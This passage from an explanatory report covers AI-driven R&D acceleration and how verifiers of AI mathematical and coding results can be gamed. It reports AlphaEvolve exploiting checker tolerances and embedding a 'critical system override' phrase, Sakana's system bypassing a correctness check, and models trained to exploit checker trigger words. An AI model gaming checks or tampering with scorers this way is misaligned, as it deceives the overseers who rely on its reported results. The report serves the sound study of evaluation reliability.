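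AI's contribution to the acceleration is even less certain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but it described its figure of about 80 percent for AI's contribution as a guess.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number in informal polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. Under Amdahl's law, individual productivity can also rise much more than company-wide speed. If AI made 55 percent of the research process 12 times faster and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before, the whole process would be only about twice as fast.

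In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

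The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who believes the company has already crossed it. When an estimate is this uncertain and this close to a threshold, how the company rounds it can determine which side the estimate appears to be on.

Outsiders still cannot check most of the audit. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.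 Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, though METR did not build the models and was able to disclose the redactions.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has separately promised to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could rate a random sample of the tasks behind the 26 percent figure and publish how often their ratings matched Claude's, without revealing the tasks.

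## Which gaming routes does an exact verifier close?

Outsiders have to take most of METR's audit on trust, but some mathematical answers come with a certificate that anyone can check. Checking the certificate also takes far less computation than finding the answer, so outsiders can realistically repeat the check.

The kissing problem is a simple example. It asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping each other. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed the three-dimensional case in 1694, and the answer is twelve. Suppose an agent claims to have fitted twelve spheres. Its certificate is a list of where their centres lie, measured from the middle of the central sphere:

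$$(\pm1,\pm1,0),\quad (\pm1,0,\pm1),\quad (0,\pm1,\pm1).$$

Each pattern stands for four vectors, one for each choice of signs, which makes twelve.

Every sphere has a radius of $\sqrt{2}/2$, so two spheres touch if their centres are exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart and overlap if they are closer. Squaring the distances turns them all into whole numbers. Every vector in the list has squared length $1+1+0=2$, so all twelve spheres touch the central one. We still have to check that no two of the twelve overlap, which means that each of the $12 \times 11/2 = 66$ pairs of centres must have a squared distance of at least 2.

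The squared distance from $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,0,1)$ is $0+1+1=2$, so these two spheres just touch. The squared distance from $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,-1,0)$ is 4. In the whole list, 24 pairs are at squared distance 2, 12 at 4, 24 at 6 and 6 at 8. None is below 2, so the twelve spheres fit.

A program that runs this check reads only the 36 integers, so the 66 comparisons come out the same even if the agent attaches a confident report or calls its method a breakthrough. If it claims thirteen spheres, at least one comparison will fail, whatever argument it gives. Hiding failures makes no difference either, because an arrangement that fits still fits even if the agent tried a million others and didn't mention them.

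The certificate proves only that twelve spheres are possible. Proving that thirteen are impossible requires an argument that covers every arrangement, which no list of centres can provide. Li (2026) argues similarly in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that a passed check supports only the claim that the candidate meets the stated constraints, and that any broader scientific claim needs further evidence.

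### Why repeated attempts are safe

With an imperfect checker, every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Suppose the checker accepts each wrong candidate with probability $e$, independently of the others. It rejects one wrong candidate with probability $1-e$, and rejects $n$ of them in a row with probability $(1-e)^n$. The chance of at least one false accept is therefore

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

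For $e = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the chance of a false accept is about 63 percent. Automated searches often make more attempts than that. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) reports that a typical run of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search system, took 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates. With the same $e$ and 5,000 wrong candidates, the chance of a false accept is over 99 percent. Keeping it below 1 percent would require a checker that passes no more than about two wrong answers in a million.

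If $e = 0$, the formula gives zero for every $n$, so an attempt that passes is equally trustworthy whether it was the agent's first or its billionth.

A checker with a small error rate can seem reliable on easy problems but pass mostly wrong answers on hard ones, where wrong attempts are much more common. If only one attempt in 100,000 is correct and the checker passes one wrong answer in 1,000, about 99 percent of the answers that pass will be wrong.

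The formula is also too optimistic for agents because it assumes that wrong candidates hit the checker's flaws only by chance. A search guided by scores favours candidates that exploit those flaws, much as MiniMax's training shifted proofs towards the kinds that its judge overrated. An agent that can read the checker's code may find the flaws deliberately. An exact verifier has no such flaws, provided its code is correct.

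### Hard-coding, selection, leaks and tampering

Of the gaming routes, an exact verifier closes persuasion most completely. Rewriting a paper can raise a model reviewer's score, but the sphere checker does not take the prose as input.

An exact verifier also closes the hard-coding route when the task asks for a single finite object. A program that prints the twelve vectors from memory has solved the sphere problem as fully as one that derives them. Hard-coding is still a way to game the benchmark when the task asks for a method that works on every input, as with the averaging script, unless the agent also supplies a proof.

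Whether an exact verifier prevents gaming by selection depends on what the developer claims. Choosing the best of a thousand attempts can't make a false answer true, but it can make an agent look more reliable than it is. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presented new mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the model solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI did not say which ones it failed to solve. That is a success rate of about 9 percent if every solution is right, but without the list of failures, readers can't tell which kinds of problem the model is good at.

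Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with code that a machine can check. For the others, readers still depend on experts or OpenAI. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) counts three withdrawn manuscripts among the release's 722, none of which had a machine-checkable proof.

Selective reporting was already common before this release. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that failures rarely get published while successes spread widely. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports his warning and a success rate of 1 to 2 percent in a database of AI attempts on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of the successes were on the easier problems.

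Leaked answers remain a problem even for a perfect verifier. An agent that copies the twelve vectors from a textbook rightly passes the check, because the spheres do fit. The check establishes that the answer is true, not that it is new or that the agent worked it out. Someone has to compare the answer with earlier work to find that out. For instance, when GPT-5.2 Pro helped prove Erdős problem 281, Tao judged its proof "rather different" from earlier proofs, although they might have influenced it.

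A correct proof may also fail to credit earlier authors. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade solutions to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten, but the experts found its citations adequate in only four.

Exact verifiers also don't check claims about how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper in its release came from one prompt to one agent, and a proof checker can confirm every theorem in the release without testing that claim. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat such claims "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

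Scorer tampering is impossible only if the verifier runs where the agent cannot reach it. The 66 comparisons are useless if the agent can replace the program that makes them. The agent should only be able to submit an answer and receive a verdict. Bérczi separates the code that proposes candidates, which may change between attempts, from the harness that judges them, which stays fixed during a run. He calls the harness "immutable mathematics" because changing it changes what the experiment means. But he revised his harnesses between runs, partly to close loopholes, so scores from different runs may not measure the same thing.

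### Why open problems help

An unsolved problem has no answer key to leak, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the system did more than recall it.

But the grader has no reference answer either, so the problem has to be one where a program can recognise a correct answer that nobody has seen before. One example is the kissing problem in eleven dimensions, which is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. That number is at least 593 and at most 868. If an agent lists 594 centres, the checker can confirm them with 176,121 pairwise comparisons, which takes a computer very little time.

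A solution to an open problem is not necessarily original. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such solutions often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. Experts can take a long time to decide how new an idea is.

### AlphaEvolve and its record on 67 problems

DeepMind used exact checks in earlier searches too. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and expanding a proposed formula shows whether it is correct. FunSearch (2023) used a language model to rewrite a short Python function that builds a mathematical object, and found large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. FunSearch typically needed millions of samples from the language model, while AlphaEvolve, which can rewrite whole files of code in any programming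 language, usually needs only thousands.

AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs. A language model writes modified versions of some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually a program supplied by the user, runs and scores each new version. The higher-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. The language model can propose any program, because only the evaluator's score determines which ones are kept.

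In the standard "search mode", each program searches for an object instead of writing one down directly. It has a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can then start a low-compute search through millions of candidates.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some already solved. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. They set out to report every problem they tried, including brief attempts, so readers can see the failures that announcements usually leave out. The results are still limited evidence about mathematics as a whole, because most of the problems involve finding an object with good numerical properties, which is what AlphaEvolve was built to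 do.

One of AlphaEvolve's improvements raised the lower bound on the kissing number in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. During the search, the evaluator used rounded arithmetic to add up a penalty for every overlapping pair of spheres, and AlphaEvolve tried to reduce the total. Once the total fell below about $10^{-20}$, a mathematical argument showed that the approximate arrangement could be made exact. The score that guides a search can therefore be approximate, provided that an exact check decides whether to accept the final answer. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited approximate checks when Georgiev and colleagues relied on those alone.

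People contributed more to some results than is clear from the final objects. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$, such as $\{0,1,4,6\}$ for $n=6$. Its efficiency is the square of the set's size divided by $n$, and lower is better. The record was $128^2/6166$, or about 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat this alone, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a known family of sets. Anyone can check the new set, but it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the people who supplied the code.

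Even a hint about the size of the best answer can change the outcome. When AlphaEvolve searched for the smallest possible Nikodym sets, it found only weak constructions until the researchers told it that a certain smaller size was possible. It then improved at once and eventually reached that size. Nobody can give such a hint for an open problem, so success at rediscovering a known result with its value in the prompt probably overstates what the system would do without it.

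AlphaEvolve also has a "generalizer mode", where it tries to write one program that works for every size of a problem. Testing such a program on many sizes cannot prove that it always works. In one study, AlphaEvolve searched spaces with finitely many points for small Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, another DeepMind system, wrote a proof for a three-dimensional construction, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. People had to check the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand, and the four-dimensional one was too difficult for AlphaProof.

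### HorizonMath

AlphaEvolve's users write an evaluator for each problem and often give the system advice. A benchmark gives every model the same problems and checkers, which makes results easier to compare. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, by Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), introduced HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems, 103 of them unsolved. The other ten have known answers and are there for calibration.

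The problems come in three kinds. The first asks for an object that may not exist, such as three mutually orthogonal $10 \times 10$ Latin squares. (In a Latin square of this size, each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces all 100 ordered pairs of symbols.) The second asks for an object that beats a published record. If the required properties are finite and discrete, as they are for the squares, a program can check either kind exactly.

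In the third and largest group, the task is to find a closed form, a finite formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. The checker computes the proposed formula and normally requires it to agree with a reference value to 20 decimal digits. Agreement is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but not a proof. An agent that computes the digits itself could adjust a formula until it fits, and seven free three-digit coefficients already allow about $10^{21}$ combinations. The prompt shows at most five significant figures of the number to make this harder.

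Agreement to 20 digits cannot distinguish a real formula from code that calculates the number by brute force. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject answers with hard-coded constants, numerical integration and other forbidden methods. This means the check for closed forms depends partly on a model judge, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can accept forbidden answers and reject valid ones.

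GPT-5.6 Sol at its "Max" setting had the best result, solving 13 of the 113 problems, or 11.5 percent. Seven of these were calibration problems, and the other 6 were among the 103 unsolved problems. Another 16 of its answers had the right numerical value but used forbidden methods. Counting them would have raised its score to 29 problems, or about 26 percent.

GPT-5.4 Pro had found three of the same six new results. Experts verified all six. One is a formula for a number that arises in a calculation about spinors, objects used in physics:

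$$\frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}}+\frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.77425.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the reference value to 140 digits. The paper also includes a derivation, which is better evidence than numerical agreement to any number of digits.

Adamczewski and Bloom criticise HorizonMath and an earlier Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, for relying on this kind of check. Epoch AI's benchmark includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*). This excludes most open questions in mathematics, which ask for a general proof. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of its open problems ask for an object that does not exist, so no answer to them can pass. Each problem also needs its own checking program, which may have errors. In July 2026, Epoch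 AI removed two problems because their checkers were not good enough at recognising correct solutions.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid these difficulties. From the 652 problems on the site that were still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. These problems became 68 conjectures written in Lean. A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Bloom checked the statements that AI had translated into Lean, because a proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

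The agent and the checker run in separate containers, which are isolated computing environments, without internet access. The agent can change anything in its own container, including its copy of Lean, but only the text of its proof leaves that container. A program called Comparator then confirms that the proof establishes exactly the right statement, that the agent has not redefined any terms in that statement, and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. It also replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each logical step.

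This closes the usual ways to tamper with the scorer, but people still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation around it. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI says that Lean surely contains bugs, though it expects false accepts to be extremely rare. The $e$ in the formula for repeated attempts is therefore very small for this benchmark but not zero.

Five models each got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

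Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, one that Erdős first posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured spending using another model's prices. At Astra's real prices, this solution cost $405 and exceeded the budget, so Epoch AI left it out of the score, although the disproof is as valid as the two that counted.

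Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent settings. Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, including the three from the first run. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. If Epoch AI had counted all five in the published score, it would have risen from 3 to 7 percent with no false proofs. Repeated attempts don't make the check of a proof less reliable, but a success rate means little unless readers know how many attempts the agent had.

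Strict checking prevents false accepts but rejects some good mathematics, so the scores may also be too low. A model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument uses a theorem that Lean's library lacks. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

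By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI lists them separately from its official runs because outside solvers did not have to keep to the same budget or number of attempts.

Those 17 problems now have published answers that future models may learn in training. A model that reproduces one will pass Comparator because the proof is correct. Epoch AI can correct for this by comparing models only on problems that were still open when the models' training data ended. The models it had evaluated by late October had no training data from after June 2026, when all 68 problems were still open. For a model trained on all the new solutions, only the other 51 problems would still test whether it can find a proof that nobody has published.

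## How do agents exploit a checker that is only approximately right?

Researchers call many tasks verifiable even though the program that checks them only approximates the specification. The program may compare decimals within a tolerance, test a condition at a hundred points of a continuous range, or run a dozen unit tests instead of trying every possible input. A checker like this can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail when an agent optimises for its score, because the wrong answers it accepts can outscore every correct one.

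### Tolerances and sample points

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. One cause was that some checkers tested a condition, such as positivity, only at separate points instead of over the whole range. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker evaluates it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on to 1. The function $-\sin^2(100\pi x)$ equals zero at all 101 points, so it passes, but it is negative everywhere in between. A finer grid would have the same flaw, because a sine wave with a higher frequency could equal zero at all of its points too.

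Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the project, describes in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) how AlphaEvolve exploited a checker's numerical tolerance. Paul Erdős had asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Their first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the checker counted their slightly different distances as equal.

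A checker that allows a small error in distances can accept a false counterexample made of eight points on a circle of diameter 1, with four close together and the other four on the opposite side. Each vertex is nearly the same distance from all four vertices across the circle. If neighbours within a group are $\delta$ apart, those four distances differ by at most about $4.5\,\delta^2$. With $\delta = 0.00001$, the difference is less than $10^{-9}$, so a checker with a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ treats the distances as equal. A stricter tolerance doesn't prevent this, because the points in each group can be placed closer together.

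The team's later checker fixed the polygon's diameter at 1 and divided each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side. In the eight-point example, the error and the divisor both shrink in proportion to $\delta^2$, so crowding the points together does not improve the score. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex is equidistant from four.

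On another problem, Georgiev and colleagues noticed the checker's flaw because they already knew the right answer. The task was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large network for every density of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangle share against density. The checker joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to make as small as possible. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two well-chosen points passes below it, through combinations of density and triangle share that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could, and its area was smaller than the proven minimum.

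The fix replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every network, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve. On an unsolved problem, there would have been no proven minimum to show that the score was wrong.

Agents can also exploit a language model that is part of the task. In one logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve had to write questions for a less capable model. Commenters on Tao's post pointed out a question in the paper that got a perfect score by including an announcement of "a critical system override" and an order to tell the truth.

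### How much a tolerance is worth

Small errors in a checker matter most when new results beat the old records by small margins. AlphaEvolve improved the results on 23 of the 67 problems, all by small margins, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

One of the problems is to place 26 discs of any size in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Suppose that, to allow for rounding, a checker accepts two discs that overlap by up to 0.000001 and a disc that sticks out over the edge by up to half that. An agent can take a valid packing and add 0.0000005 to every radius. Two discs that used to touch now overlap by exactly 0.000001, so the packing still passes. The sum of the radii has grown by

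$$26 \times 0.0000005 = 0.000013.$$

That would make no difference to AlphaEvolve's first packings, which beat the earlier ones in the third decimal place. But other researchers have since improved those packings in later decimal places, and a short new AlphaEvolve run then beat the improvements. Georgiev and colleagues expect further gains to depend largely on how much computation people use. If the next record is ahead by less than 0.000013, a checker with this tolerance cannot establish whether it is real.

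The simplest repair is to subtract 0.0000005 from every radius and check the packing again with no tolerance. If the program stores all positions and radii as fractions, it can do this without rounding. Discs $i$ and $j$, with centres $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_j,y_j)$ and radii $r_i$ and $r_j$, do not overlap if

$$(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2 \ge (r_i+r_j)^2.$$

The formula needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are exact for fractions. Checking 26 discs takes 325 comparisons between pairs and 104 with the edges. A packing that still beats the record after shrinking is a real record, and the shrinking lowers its score by only 0.000013.

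Some numbers, such as $\sqrt2$, cannot be written as fractions. A program can handle these with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, such as 1.41421 and 1.41422. The program rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every step, and accepts an answer only if the condition holds even in the worst case. Tao recommends exact or interval arithmetic, together with worst-case scoring wherever a measurement is uncertain.

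His team applied this to the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass around a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the sofa's position only at separate moments lets it cut through the wall between them. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. In a three-dimensional version of the problem, they could guarantee a volume of at least 1.81 for AlphaEvolve's best sofa, although they estimate the real volume at 1.84. The guaranteed volume is enough to support the claim of an improvement, since two earlier designs had estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77.

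Shrinking doesn't work when the specification demands an exact equality. Spherical designs, for example, are sets of points on a sphere over which certain polynomials must have exactly the same average as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted sets with an error below $10^{-8}$, some of them with fewer points than any in the literature. They call these sets only high-precision candidates, because a result also needs a proof that an exact solution lies close by, which they left for future work. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* also requires that any mathematical discovery made by an AI method have either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert's certification.

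Exact checking can also restrict what an agent may submit. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, rounded arithmetic cannot determine whether a point lies exactly on a line, so the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines described by fractions. This made the check exact but ruled out some valid arrangements.

### Checking speed

In benchmarks that measure code speed, the output check is often as inexact as the timing. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so the checker has to accept output that differs slightly from the original program's.

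In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed the kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard PyTorch code. Outsiders tested the published kernels and soon found one that was slower than the code it was meant to replace. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and said it would revise its claims.

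A 100-fold speed-up over a library that many engineers have tuned should be reason enough to inspect the checker, but a false 10 percent speed-up would be much harder to notice.

### Test suites err in both directions

A test suite can pass wrong code because it checks too little, or fail correct code because it checks too much, for instance by requiring the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the task description.

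SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software bugs, had some tests that could reject valid solutions and some that accepted wrong ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks for OpenAI. The developers flagged 61.1 percent for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. A year later, another group found that 26 of these 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. SWE-bench Pro and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench were similarly released, audited by outsiders and then repaired.

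The number of faults found in a checker depends on how hard someone looks for them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an automated attack on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The attack found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests on 18.4 percent of the tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5 percent with repeated attempts. Both rates are far higher than 26 in 500, or 5.2 percent. An agent that optimises against the tests is more like the attacker than an ordinary programmer, so the attack's rates are the better guide to what it could exploit.

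Zhang and colleagues audited official verifiers by giving them answers whose correctness they already knew. For each SWE-bench Verified task, they submitted the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch with one added line missing. Sound tests accept the first and reject the second. The correct verdict on the third is less clear because the missing line might not matter, so a person examined every unexpected verdict. Depending on the benchmark, they also repeated the runs to see whether the verdict changed, and deleted individual checks from the verifier to see whether their answers were varied enough to reveal the missing check.

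The audit certified 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 89 from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, 39 from the science benchmark TB-Science and 33 from Terminal-Bench. We can't calculate the share of faulty verifiers from these counts, because Zhang and colleagues also excluded tasks whose reference solution failed in their computing environment. But the audit found defects in official verifiers, and anyone with a reference solution can repeat the method.

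Stricter tests written by a language model often reject correct solutions instead of accepting wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a system in which an agent writes a verifier from the task alone, without seeing a solution. They scored how well its verdicts agreed with those of the certified official verifiers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Veritas scored between 0.47 and 0.79 on four benchmarks, higher than seven other agent harnesses running the same model. When its verifiers were wrong, they mostly rejected correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites, where 61.9 percent of the time the new tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

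Checkers of mathematical answers also tend to be too strict. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". One study that Gupta and Joshi cite examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5 percent were correct. Another tested four configurations of common answer checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8 percent of them and the most lenient 95.2 percent, so two developers could publish very different scores for the same answers. These checkers can also be too loose. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, as a checker with a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would.

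When model judges err, they more often accept failed work than reject correct work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) reports false-accept rates of at least 45 percent for one earlier model-based checker of web tasks and at least 22 percent for another.

A simple formula shows what errors in both directions do to a score. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, $a$ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and $r$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The reported score is then

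$$s = a + (1-a-r)\,p.$$

If $a = 5$ percent and $r = 20$ percent, an agent that solves 10 percent of the tasks scores 12.5 percent, which is too high, and one that solves 80 percent scores 65 percent, which is too low. Only an agent that solves 20 percent gets the right score, and a perfect agent gets 80 percent. Faulty tests can make a weak agent look better than it is and hide later progress. The formula assumes that every agent faces the same error rates. An agent that learns to exploit the tests raises $a$ for itself, and its score can approach 100 percent even if it solves no more tasks.

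### What wrong verdicts do to training

When an approximate checker supplies the reward in training, the kind of error it makes matters more than how often it makes it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

The training methods they review typically compare each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose the checker makes its mistakes at random. False accepts then raise the expected score of every attempt by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes this. What remains is the difference between the expected reward for a correct attempt, $1-r$, and for a wrong one, $a$:

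$$J = 1 - a - r.$$

With the error rates from the last example, $J$ is 0.75, so the training signal is a quarter weaker but still favors correct attempts. At $J = 0$, correct and wrong attempts receive the same average reward, and the model learns nothing. Below zero, wrong attempts receive more reward on average, and training makes the model worse.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards, but the amount varies by model. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on the mathematics test MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of the questions were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

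In a programming experiment that held $J$ at 0.3, false accepts lowered the model's score more than false rejects did. The model scored 20.8 percent with a correct checker, 16.0 percent when most of the checker's errors were false rejects, and 14.6 percent when most were false accepts.

Systematic errors can be much worse, because something in the answer triggers them. Egashira and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi cite, trained models on arithmetic problems with a checker that was reliable except for such triggers. When the checker also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", the model ended up solving 0.6 percent of problems on its first attempt, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean checker. When it instead rewarded wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", the solve rate levelled off at 64.3 percent.

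A model can't learn to exploit random false accepts, because no feature of its answers predicts them. But if a particular feature reliably makes the checker accept wrong answers, training rewards the model every time it uses that feature. Each reward makes the model use it more often, so a loophole that affected few answers at the start of training can affect nearly all of them by the end.

A loophole comes to dominate a model's behavior only if the model finds it often enough and scores higher by using it than by doing the task honestly. In these experiments, a trigger that worked only half the time did not become dominant. By the same logic, a weak model may not exploit a loophole that a stronger one would find.

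Some systematic checker errors inflate the score without changing the model much. The tests in MBPP, for example, accept some wrong programs. Training with these tests raised the training reward by about 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2 points. The false accepts did not become more common over 800 training steps, apparently because the model had no reliable way to trigger them. It would still have been wrong to report the training reward as progress.

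Models also adapt to systematic false rejects. When a checker rejected answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The switch does little harm to the mathematics, but false rejects also withhold rewards for good work. In another study, correcting an ordinary rule-based checker's false rejects raised a model's final accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5 percent.

A model can exploit a checker that tests only part of what the task requires. On a set of logic puzzles, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether their answer labelled the given examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74 percent of the hard puzzles. Defenders of program-based rewards argue that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, a view that Gupta and Joshi cite from an earlier survey, but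 this holds only for the property that the program tests.

The evidence on training has gaps. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Research agents may be more exposed to verifier errors than these models because they take more steps and can inspect more of their surroundings, but Gupta and Joshi found no study of how such errors affect the training of agents on long tasks.

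Repairing the checker often takes little work. In one set of programming tasks, fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false accepts, and an automated repair loop fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Adding occasional correct verdicts is less effective. When Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed checker with a perfect one, they had to use the perfect one every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

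## What if the verifier is sound but the target is wrong?

A checker that makes no mistakes can still accept a correct answer to the wrong question. Formal proof is the clearest example, because proof checkers are so reliable that most remaining errors are in what people ask them to check.

### What Lean's kernel certifies

Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to translate the theorem and its proof from ordinary mathematical language into a formal language such as Lean, which mathematicians call formalisation. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. But the kernel never receives the original theorem, so it also accepts a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

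*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties of a good formalisation: Lean accepts the code, the proof has no gaps, the formal statement says exactly what the original theorem says, and the formal proof follows the original argument. Lean can certify the first two, but the other two require a judge because checking them means comparing the formal text with an informal one.

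### How a formal statement goes wrong

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtracting one natural number from another in Lean has to give a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a problem about the quantity

$$P = t^2 - 12t + 180,$$

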